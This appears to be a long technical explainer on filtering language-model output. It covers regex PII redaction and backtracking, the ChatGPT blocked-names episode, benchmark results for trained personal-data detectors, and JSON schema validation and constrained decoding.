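The 100 items that the first design missed were the names of the applicants' referees, one on each résumé. It caught the other eight of the nine items on each résumé, or 88.9%, and this figure would have been lower if each applicant had listed two referees. Of the 800 items caught, 200 were the applicants' first and last names, which the known-name rule found. Without that rule, the patterns would have caught 600 of 900 items, or 66.7%, which is close to the 62.5% in the x402 study.

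The other designs' perfect scores depend just as much on the data. All the résumés followed one template, and the 100 referees shared only five names. Yashwant and colleagues expect every design to miss some cases in real text. All four designs kept all 600 business terms, but the three with a model needed a list of exceptions because the model sometimes labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

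The timing results are likely to carry over better. The language-model call took a median of 9,120 milliseconds, and even the slowest redaction design added only 0.41%, so developers have little reason to leave out the name model to save time. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a US government tool that also uses patterns with validity checks to find structured identifiers and a small model to find names and street addresses.

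None of these systems checked a model's answers. Stantchev cleaned payment data, Yashwant and colleagues cleaned text on its way to a model, and Rampart cleans a user's message before it leaves the browser. Answers contain more running prose than web addresses do, which should help an NER model. But a model can write the same number in many formats, including in words, and the patterns in these studies had to handle only a few.

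### Patterns that run slowly

A regex usually takes a fraction of a millisecond, but a badly built one can take hours on certain texts. Many programming languages use a backtracking engine, which tries one way of matching the text and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. Suppose a developer wants to find reference numbers made up of digits, with optional hyphens, that end in the letter K:

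`([0-9]+-?)+K`

The inner plus sign allows a group of one or more digits, and the outer one allows one or more groups. Since the hyphen is optional, the engine can treat 1234 as a single group, as 1 and 234, as 12 and 34, and so on. A group may or may not end between any two neighbouring digits, so n digits can be divided in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. If a K follows, the first attempt succeeds. If not, the engine may try every division before the match fails.

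Ten digits can be divided into groups in 512 ways and 30 digits in about 537 million, and each further digit doubles the number. A user who asks for π to 50 decimal places could stall this filter unintentionally.

The developer can avoid the problem by requiring a hyphen between groups:

`[0-9]+(-[0-9]+)*-?K`

This matches the same reference numbers but leaves only one way to divide the digits. The SSN patterns are similarly safe because each part has a fixed length. A developer could also use an engine such as Google's RE2, which follows all the possibilities at once, so its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. RE2 does not support the `(?!` parts of the stricter SSN pattern, so the developer would have to exclude 000 and 666 in ordinary code.

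A time limit helps with any engine, but the developer must then decide what to do with text the filter hasn't finished checking. Stantchev's software blocks the payment if the personal-data filter fails, on the grounds that a delayed payment does less harm than a leaked name.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In the best-known case of a fixed rule applied to output, ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". Users discovered this around the end of November 2024. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

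The evidence suggests that the error came from a check on the model's output. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, it appeared even when a user typed the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left, so the correct spelling could occur only in the answer. In an essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, described the same failure with any question "for which my name is the answer". The software developer Willison (2024) noted that the fault affected only the ChatGPT apps, not the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. This suggests that the cause was a rule in the apps' software rather than a refusal learned in training.

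Some of the six had complained about ChatGPT or OpenAI's use of their data. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery. About a month later, a Techdirt reader noticed that Hood's name broke the chatbot. Turley, another law professor, said ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using European law to have his data deleted. Zittrain said he had never asked for a block.

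In a comment under the Techdirt article, the journalist Benj Edwards wrote that the names were in a hard-coded filter that began with Hood's case in April 2023. OpenAI did not confirm this, saying only that a tool had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* OpenAI removed that block within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names were still blocked on 4 December.

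The rule stopped the name even in answers to indirect questions, but it applied to everyone called David Mayer, and to true statements as well as false ones. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had spent his last years with blocked payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used the same name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the rule was related to his case.

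Ending the whole chat was also out of proportion, since ChatGPT could have kept the name out of its answer by redacting two words. According to Entrepreneur, Ars Technica suggested that this gave attackers a new way to interfere with the chatbot. Techdirt objected that hard-coding names is neither sustainable nor scalable. Each name added to such a list also blocks everyone else who shares it.

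## How much better are trained detectors of personal data?

Trained detectors find most of the names that regular expressions miss. They add little for Social Security numbers and other identifiers with a fixed format, and some do worse than regular expressions. Their overall accuracy is hard to state because researchers disagree about what counts as personal data. One detector's recall for Social Security numbers in the same texts was either 92% or 24%, depending on whose labels the researchers used.

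### From labels to spans

A named-entity recognition (NER) model gives every token in a text a label. Many such models use a scheme called BIOES, whose letters stand for beginning, inside, outside, end and single. If each word is one token, the sentence "Greta Fontaine lives at 12 Mill Lane" should get these labels:

| Greta | Fontaine | lives | at | 12 | Mill | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
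| B-person | E-person | O | O | B-address | I-address | E-address |

Software then joins each beginning label to the next end label. This gives two spans to redact, a name and an address. A one-word name would get the label S-person.

Privacy Filter, a free detector that OpenAI (2026) released in April, works this way. It has eight categories, including names, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. Each category has four labels (B, I, E and S), and the O label brings the total to 33 labels. In each layer, the detector processes a token using the 128 tokens on either side of it. It can therefore use the word "called" in "Rose called" as evidence that Rose is a person.

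Picking the likeliest label for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 0.9 for B-address, "Mill" 0.5 for O and 0.45 for I-address, and "Lane" 0.8 for E-address. The likeliest labels are B, O and E, an address that stops in the middle. A decoder instead scores whole sequences. In simplified form, the score of labels y₁ to y_T is:

S(y) = Σₜ log P(yₜ) + Σₜ b(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

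Here P(yₜ) is the model's probability for the label at token t, and b is an adjustment for each pair of neighbouring labels. For forbidden pairs, such as B followed by O, b is minus infinity. If b is zero for permitted pairs, the sequence B, I, E has the highest probability, 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.324, so the filter removes the whole address.

Seven tokens have 33⁷, or about 43 billion, possible label sequences. The Viterbi algorithm avoids checking them all by keeping only the best sequence that ends in each label as it moves along the text. Users of Privacy Filter can change the adjustments to make spans easier to start and continue, which raises recall but redacts more harmless text.

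Presidio uses patterns to detect structured items and NER to detect names and places. Its default NER model is a general one from the spaCy library (Zafar and Nowaczyk, *Mind the Gap*, 2026).

### How well Privacy Filter works with and without clues

OpenAI's best-known result for Privacy Filter is on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages. Counted by token, the filter had 94.0% precision, 98.0% recall and an F1 of 0.960. F1 fell to 0.926 when the boundaries of each item also had to match.

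The F1 of 0.960 already includes some rule-based corrections to the benchmark's labels. OpenAI then had GPT-5.4 review items that Privacy Filter had flagged and the benchmark had not. GPT-5.4 found about 10,000 missing labels, and adding them raised F1 to 0.974. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. But the review covered only items that Privacy Filter had flagged, so anything that both the detector and the original labels missed still doesn't count as an error.

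On SPY, a synthetic set of medical and legal questions, the detector's F1 was only 0.545. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question, so a detector that also flags the name of that person's doctor loses precision. The dataset also contains unusual account numbers, which lower recall. After OpenAI fine-tuned the detector on 1% of SPY's training data, F1 rose to 0.879, and with 10% it rose to 0.962. Much of that gain probably came from learning SPY's labelling rules.

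Another OpenAI test, more relevant to chatbot replies, measured how much the detector relies on a clue such as the phrase "my home landline number". It used about 1,200 short English examples for each position of the clue.

| Item | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Account numbers | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
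| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Passwords and other credentials | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

Without a clue in the surrounding text, the detector missed more than two-thirds of phone numbers. When a reply gives only the digits, a trained detector, like a keyword rule, needs the question as well. The clue also has to be fairly close to the number. In some of OpenAI's examples, the writer announced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later, and recall fell as the distance between the two grew.

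Unusual formats cause misses as well. When the examples spelled out digits as words, recall was 67.4%, although a clue was often present.

Privacy Filter can also remove too much. In a business email that OpenAI uses as an example in its announcement, the detector removes the sender's name, phone number and email address, but also a product's launch date, which identifies nobody. OpenAI warns in the model card that the detector is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee", and recommends keeping human review for highly sensitive work.

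### Privacy Filter against other detectors

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) compared the detector with others on 32 test sets in 14 languages. The table shows F1 scores on six English sets of personal data. GLiNER is a named-entity recognition (NER) model that accepts the categories to look for as words, and GPT-4o is an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Test set | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
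|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, general | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron-PII, general | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Kiji, customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel, finance | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY, medical | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| SPY, legal | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio's default settings on every set, but its F1 exceeded 0.6 only on data from AI4Privacy, which also made the benchmark used for OpenAI's 0.960 score. These scores are stricter than token scores, because a detector that found "Dr Greta Fontaine" where the label said "Greta Fontaine" would get no credit.

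Most of Privacy Filter's errors were false alarms. On the medical questions, it found 81.8% of the labelled items, but only 32.4% of what it flagged had a matching label. Some of the other flags were probably real personal data about people whose data SPY doesn't label. On the financial texts, it had more misses than false alarms. It found 49.0% of the labelled items, and 63.8% of what it flagged had a matching label. It detected formatted account numbers well but missed details in running text, such as employers' names.

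Uppala also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on small amounts of labelled data. It outperformed the unmodified Privacy Filter after about 500 examples on AI4Privacy and after 100 on customer-support messages in French, German and Spanish. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, which had to find personal data but not name its category. Uppala also counted any overlap as a match when scoring the XLM-RoBERTa baseline, but required correct boundaries from Privacy Filter. If the fine-tuned versions were scored as loosely as the baseline, XLM-RoBERTa would need more examples than reported to overtake Privacy Filter. Still, these results and OpenAI's on SPY suggest that a few hundred labelled examples of a company's own text can matter more than its choice of detector.

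Uppala reports F1 scores of only 0.038 for Persian and 0.027 for Ukrainian, which use non-Latin scripts. These scores come from a general name-recognition benchmark that labels people in news and encyclopedia text, many of them public figures, whom Privacy Filter is meant to ignore. Privacy Filter also scored only about 0.05 for Italian and 0.07 for Portuguese on that benchmark, although both use the Latin alphabet. On OpenAI's own synthetic personal data, its F1 was 0.878 for Arabic, 0.895 for Russian and 0.758 for Hausa, which had the lowest score of the 13 languages tested. These figures are more relevant, though they come from the developer. Uppala's advice to avoid the detector for non-Latin scripts therefore has little support, and Uppala notes that it needs further testing.

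### When the labels disagree

In October 2026, Hsu and Berlin of Cisco published *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, which measured how much a detector's score depends on the labels. They wrote detailed definitions for 12 kinds of identifier, had GPT-5 Mini use them to relabel about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, and trained a small detector on the results. They also relabelled two test sets, AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII, so that they could score each detector on the same texts with both the original and the new labels.

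Hsu and Berlin first set each detector's thresholds on 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. For each category, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of conversations. With 12 categories, false alarms could still affect up to 1.2% of conversations. They wanted a realistic limit because detectors that do well on benchmarks can flag a lot of harmless traffic. They credit this finding to PII-TRACE, a 2026 benchmark of conversations with AI assistants. The recall figures, however, come from the two test sets, which are synthetic.

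The new and old labels for AI4Privacy differed most for card, driving licence, passport, Social Security and tax numbers. Of the examples marked in either set as containing one of these items, 59–86% were marked only in the original labels, depending on the category. One of them reads "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" The number was originally labelled as a passport number, but the sentence doesn't mention a passport, and Cisco's definition requires the context to make the category clear.

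The table shows recall for Cisco's detector and one from NVIDIA. The first three rows use AI4Privacy and the last uses Nemotron-PII.

| Item | Cisco detector, new labels | Cisco detector, original labels | NVIDIA detector, new labels | NVIDIA detector, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card numbers | 97.6% | 95.5% | 68.5% | 57.3% |
| Tax numbers | 85.4% | 39.4% | 63.7% | 24.3% |
| Social Security numbers | 92.3% | 23.7% | 49.4% | 12.6% |
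| IP addresses | 98.6% | 99.9% | 72.1% | 99.5% |

Each detector gave the same output under both sets of labels, so the 69-point difference for Social Security numbers comes entirely from the labels. For IP addresses, the new labels add items instead of removing them, because Nemotron-PII had not separately labelled addresses inside web links. NVIDIA trained its detector on Nemotron-PII, and the detector apparently learned not to flag those addresses.

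Neither set of labels is always right. Hsu and Berlin had two language models judge a sample of the disputed AI4Privacy examples, and the models favored the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. In some of the remaining cases, the format itself was good evidence, as with a number formatted like a Swiss social security number.

The right label also depends on the filter's purpose. Cisco's definition suits a scanner of general traffic, which would otherwise flag every order number. If an assistant answers a question with only a stranger's passport number, that is a leak, but Cisco's labels might not count it. OpenAI's test without clues does count such cases, which is one reason recall on that test is so much lower.

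A headline score therefore measures how well a detector agrees with a particular set of labels. Rankings are somewhat more stable than scores. Cisco's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under its own labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones, which it had never trained on. But the size of a lead can depend heavily on the labels. On IP addresses, Cisco's detector led NVIDIA's by 0.4 points under one set and by 27 points under the other.

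Developers also have an advantage when they build the test. GLiNER Guard found 87.1% of structured identifiers in its makers' own dataset and 70.8% in another, according to *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026). That study therefore excludes a tool's results on its makers' data from its verdict. The same caution applies to Opami's claim that its model misses 8.3% of private data and Google's tool 59.5%, because the figures come from Opami's own benchmark, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*.

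### Untidy text

Zafar and Nowaczyk tested how well detectors work on text written the way people actually type. They generated 100 tidy English examples and 560 untidy ones with features such as typos, missing punctuation, abbreviations and mixed languages. They compared spaCy, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model that they prompted to list personal data. The table gives recall for Presidio and Qwen. On names and places, spaCy had the same recall as Presidio, which uses spaCy to detect both.

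| Item | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, untidy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, untidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Places | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Social Security numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Card numbers | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |

Presidio's patterns found every Social Security number, even in messy text, but missed card numbers with unusual spacing and email addresses written with "at" and "dot". Its date detector flagged stray numbers such as 6574, so fewer than half of the dates of birth it reported were correct.

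The fall in Qwen's recall overstates how much worse it would do as a redaction filter. Qwen often labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers, or treated a city as part of a street address. The study counts both as misses, but a filter that removes everything flagged would still have removed the text. Many of the places Qwen missed also had names made up by the software that generated the test, such as "Kellieborough". More seriously, Qwen returned unreadable output for 14 of the untidy examples, so it detected nothing in them.

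Zafar and Nowaczyk propose running all three kinds of detector and merging their results, but they did not test the combination. On untidy text, spaCy missed 4.9% of names and Qwen missed 22.3%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only about 1.1%. But their misses are probably related, because some names are difficult for both. The merged system would also include the false alarms of every detector in it.

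### Personal data in a model's reasoning

Few studies test detectors on language model output. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues did so in *Safer Reasoning Traces* (March 2026). They put 11 kinds of synthetic personal data into prompts for six models, then asked for the data back. The average leakage rate was 52.3% when they asked directly and 86.3% when they also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.3 repeated Social Security numbers in 4% of direct tests and in all tests with reasoning.

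The prompts asked for the data, so these rates don't estimate leakage in normal use. They do show that a filter that checks only the final answer may miss leaks. Users can sometimes read a model's reasoning, and a company may store it in logs, so the filter has to check the reasoning too.

Ahrend and colleagues then compared five filters on these outputs. They measured recall and a risk-weighted F1 score. Card and Social Security numbers had a weight of 9; contact details, dates of birth and device addresses had a weight of 3; and names, sex, job titles and employers had a weight of 1.

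| Filter | Recall | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41.4% | 0.632 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 32.1% | 0.310 |
| GLiNER2, an NER model | 56.0% | 0.841 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49.2% | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 84.8% | 0.741 |

The patterns covered only seven of the 11 kinds of data, but those seven carried 33 of the 37 points of weight, which helps explain why the patterns did much better on the weighted score than on recall. They were also crude, relying mainly on a hyphen to recognize a Social Security number, so better patterns might have scored higher. Claude Opus found the most items overall, while GLiNER2 was better at finding the most sensitive ones.

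No filter was best for every model. Claude Opus had a weighted F1 above 0.99 on outputs from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.256 on those from DeepSeek-R1, where the simple patterns scored highest, at 0.637. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning may have put the data into forms that are harder to recognise. All six models are now old, so the ranking may have changed, but a company would still need to test a filter on the model whose outputs it will check.

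During development, the researchers found that a language model acting as judge could give long answers that risked exposing the personal data again, so they restricted it to a fixed output format.

### Disclosures without an identifier

Suppose the retailer's assistant tells one customer that another buyer of the same pushchair is a vet who moved to the town last year and has twins. The reply contains no name, number or address. If the town has 20 vets, one resident in 100 arrived last year and one in 50 has twins, then, assuming these details are unrelated, the expected number of vets who fit by chance is 20 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.004. The description therefore almost certainly fits only one person, and her neighbours will know who she is.

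Privacy Filter has no category for occupations or family circumstances. Ahrend and colleagues note that job titles, city names and biographical details may be sensitive only in combination. Removing every such detail would leave little useful text.

The details may also arrive in separate messages. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) points out that a detector that checks each message alone cannot track how the details accumulate. The paper proposes a filter that stores earlier fragments and separates them by speaker. Even this filter would not account for what else is public. An AI agent with web search can look for matching details elsewhere, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) examines this danger for already anonymised text.

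Context matters for ordinary identifiers too. *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in group conversations, cites *Privacy as contextual integrity*, a 2004 article by the legal and information scholar Helen Nissenbaum. She argues that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the expectations under which someone shared the information. For example, a customer expects a retailer to give her phone number to the delivery driver but not to another customer, yet a detector gives the number the same label in both cases.

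Language models do not yet judge context reliably either. Shen et al. (2026) found in *PII-Bench* that current models detect personal data adequately but struggle to decide which items a user's question requires, especially when a text concerns several people.

A user can also change what is appropriate partway through a conversation. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) examines documents that language models wrote after a user had withdrawn a piece of information. Readers who saw only the finished document could recover the withdrawn item in about 13–14% of cases, often because the model had left a sentence that referred to the change. Deleting that sentence reduced the number of documents that revealed the item from 303 to 24 out of 1,239. A detector of names and numbers could not identify the withdrawn items unless the system kept a record of them and passed it to the detector.

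## What does schema validation guarantee?

When a language model's output goes to a program, the developer can specify in advance what the output may contain, usually in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data. JSON is a text format that stores values in named fields. Schema validation can guarantee that an output has the right fields and that each value is of a permitted kind, but not that the values are true or safe to disclose.

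### A refund form

Suppose the retailer's refund assistant must return a status from a list of four, an amount of at most 50 and a short note. This schema states those rules:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {"enum": ["approved", "denied", "needs_review", "needs_info"]},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 50},
    "note": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}
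  },
  "required": ["status", "amount", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word `enum` introduces a closed list of values. The last two lines make all three fields compulsory and rule out any others. If a customer reports that a mug costing 18.50 arrived broken, this answer is valid:

```json
{"status": "approved", "amount": 18.50, "note": "Mug arrived broken."}
```

The next answer is invalid, because "refunded" is not on the list and the quotation marks turn the amount from a number into text:

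```json
{"status": "refunded", "amount": "18.50", "note": "Mug arrived broken."}
```

But this one is valid:

```json
{"status": "approved", "amount": 50, "note": "Broken. Also call 020 7946 0018."}
```

The amount is wrong, since the mug cost 18.50, and the phone number belongs to another customer. The validator still accepts the answer because 50 is within the limit and the note is a string of fewer than 200 characters. A personal-data detector could search the note, but such detectors also make errors.

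### Checking the answer and trying again

The simplest way to enforce a schema is to check the finished answer. A parser reads the answer as JSON, and a validator compares the result with the schema. If either step fails, the software sends the error message back to the model, which generates another answer. After a set number of failed attempts, the software passes the case to a person.

This guarantees that every answer the receiving program gets has passed the validator, but not that it will get an answer. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, asked a small Llama model for JSON without enforcing the format. It produced valid output for 90% of a set of simple function-call schemas, but for only 13% of a set with 100 to 500 fields each. If attempts were independent, three tries would reduce the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% on the simple schemas, but only from 87% to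 66% on the larger ones.

Repeated attempts are often far from independent. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked Gemma 2 9B to answer 1,319 mathematics questions in JSON. It solved 88.4% of them, but a strict parser rejected every answer because the model had put code-block markers around it. GPT-4o also added these markers. Retrying with the same prompt would not have helped, but a line of code could have removed the markers. An explicit instruction to leave them out raised Gemma's rate of correct, usable answers from zero to about 80% on a validation set.

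Retrying can also hide an error. If the model proposes a refund of 120 and the error message gives the maximum as 50, the model may change the refund to 50. The new answer passes validation, although the case should probably have been sent to a person.

### Excluding tokens during generation

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is choosing tokens, whereas an output filter would detect them afterward. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters may follow which. Then, as Geng and colleagues describe, before picking each token it works out which ones the grammar permits after the text so far and removes all the others. The grammar permits the token that ends the text only once the JSON is complete.

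If P(s) is the model's probability for a permitted token s, its new probability is:

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z

Here Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens. Suppose that after `"status": "` the model gives "refunded" a probability of 0.6, "approved" 0.3 and "denied" 0.1, and that each word is one token. The grammar excludes "refunded", so Z is 0.4. The probability of "approved" rises to 0.75 and that of "denied" to 0.25.

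The software looks only at the next token, so it can force the model into a valid answer the model would not otherwise have given. Suppose the model is about to write a refund of 120, one digit per token. The grammar permits 1 and then 12, but not a third digit, because 120 is above the limit. The model has to end the number or add decimals, and the assistant refunds 12. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which a model that would have written "89,000" can't use a comma and ends up with 890000.

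### Where the guarantee stops

Vendors make strong claims about constrained decoding. In *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), Anthropic promises that responses will always match the developer's schema. OpenAI makes the same promise in its developer guide, *Structured outputs*, and lists not having to validate or retry responses as a benefit, but the guide later gives two exceptions.

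One exception is truncation. If the model reaches its token limit, the text may stop at `{"status": "approved", "amount": 18`. A strict parser rejects this, but a program that "repairs" it by adding a closing bracket would lose the note and 50 pence of the refund. The other exception is refusal. A model that declines for safety reasons may not follow the schema, so the receiving program needs a separate way to handle refusals. OpenAI marks them so that software can detect them.

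Unsupported schema features are a more common problem. JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and no framework that Geng and colleagues tested handled all of them. Some services refuse a schema they can't enforce. According to AWS's *Structured output*, Amazon's Bedrock service returns an error before the model generates anything. Other software accepts the schema and ignores part of it, which is more dangerous because the developer may not notice.

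Geng and colleagues measured both problems. They collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six frameworks: the open-source Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar, and the built-in features of OpenAI and Gemini. The table shows how many schemas each framework accepted and how many it produced valid output for. Gemini is missing from the last two columns because it supported too few of the large schemas.

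| Framework | Function-call schemas accepted | Valid output | Schemas with 100–500 fields accepted | Valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | – | – |

OpenAI accepted few of the large schemas but produced valid output for all of those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more than two-thirds of them and produced valid output for fewer than half of those it accepted. The open-source frameworks all ran the same 1-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI and Gemini used their own, so the figures reflect differences between the models as well as the enforcement software. Geng and colleagues also counted a framework as failing if it took more than 40 seconds to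 process a schema or to generate the output, which explains most of Outlines' poor results.

A second test used the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid example in 38 categories, and Guidance in only one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema in 25 categories, and XGrammar in only three.

These results date from early 2025, and the software has changed since, but the problem remains. *DConstrain* (October 2026) reports 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted complete JSON that broke the original rules. One of them uses the keyword `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one of several types, and lists both "integer" and "number". The value 5 matches both, so a strict validator rejects it. This error is harmless, but ignoring `"maximum": 50` would not be. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026)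 notes that how strictly vendors' features enforce a schema also varies between versions. The retailer should therefore run an ordinary validator on every answer, even if the vendor promises it will pass.

When a schema is complicated, a vendor's enforcement can even reduce the number of usable answers. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, using schemas with 12 to 369 fields. The models gave valid output in 107 of 210 attempts when the schema was only in the prompt, but in just 77 with the vendors' enforcement switched on. Most of the drop came from the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs from the prompt alone but which all three vendors' systems refused to enforce. No model produced valid output for the 369-field financial report schema with either method.

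### Valid answers with wrong values

Schema validity is a poor guide to accuracy. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a checked reference. The 5,324 texts were 5,000 encyclopedia passages, 209 scanned documents that software had converted to text, and 115 meeting transcripts.

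Every model passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. GPT-5.4 passed 99.3% of the checks but got 79.8% of the values right. An invalid answer scored zero on both measures, so the gap of almost 20 points comes from answers that passed the check. The highest value accuracy for any model was 83.0% on the encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35, but a model entered "25 to 35". No schema could catch that error, because both are plausible age ranges.

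These figures overstate the true error rate because the benchmark required an exact match. "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American", and a correct list in a different order could lose most of its points. GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% on a more lenient measure that gives credit for shared words. Newer models may do better.

Singh and colleagues also tested three of the models on the meeting transcripts using the vendors' own schema enforcement. Value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. The share of valid answers rose by almost 10 points for both Gemini models but fell by 6 for GPT-5.4. The paper does not explain the fall. One possible cause is that answers were cut off at the test's limit of 2,048 tokens.

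Enforcement helps more when a model's answer has the right content but the wrong form. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without enforcement, each model gave valid answers on 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either of two enforcement frameworks, every answer was valid. Two models had written receipt prices as text, and enforcement corrected every one. The content score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.77 to 0.99 with XGrammar.

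The remaining errors were failures to do the task. One prompt required a web search and an email, but the smallest model's answer included only the search. The answer was still valid because the schema required at least one action. The Llama model's answer included both and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

Several studies in 2026 reported that enforcing a schema makes small models less accurate. The most striking result is in *The Constraint Tax*, where Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for JSON, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. When the software enforced the schema, all were valid but only 48.0% were correct. In 102 of the 104 wrong entries, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an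 entry for 180 minutes.

Ray also ran a larger test on short reasoning problems with three models. Enforcement raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers without enforcement, however, were in a form that a program couldn't use. The share of all answers that were both correct and usable fell by one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%. One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement.

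Galeone and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With enforcement, between 15% and 52% of answers to grade-school mathematics questions were correct and valid, compared with 84–87% for prompts that another model had optimised. Enforced answers also took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as unformatted ones. However, the prompts in the enforced tests contained no explicit instructions about the format, so the comparison is weak evidence of how enforcement performs with a good prompt.

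*The Format Tax*, by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), measures the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models with no required format, with a prompt that asked for one, and with the same prompt plus enforcement. They left out tests that enforced a format without describing it, because the output was incoherent. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and often gained some. So most of the loss came from making the model solve a problem and format the answer at the same time, and this may be a weakness of particular models.

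In October, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further and proved that enforcement can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. Let Y be the correct answer, made up of T tokens, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. With the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, the probability of Y under enforcement is:

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

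No Zₜ is greater than 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability. If "approved" is the right status in the refund example, enforcement raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.75. But the proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. If the right decision is a partial refund and the list has no such status, enforcement reduces its probability to zero. A list should therefore include a value such as "needs_review" for cases the developer did not foresee. The proof also does not cover rules that restrict the model's reasoning, and such rules may help or harm.

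Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models and found that enforcement consistently matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. The most reliable gains, of up to 17.4%, came from restricting the permitted values. One restriction required an answer of exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four words.

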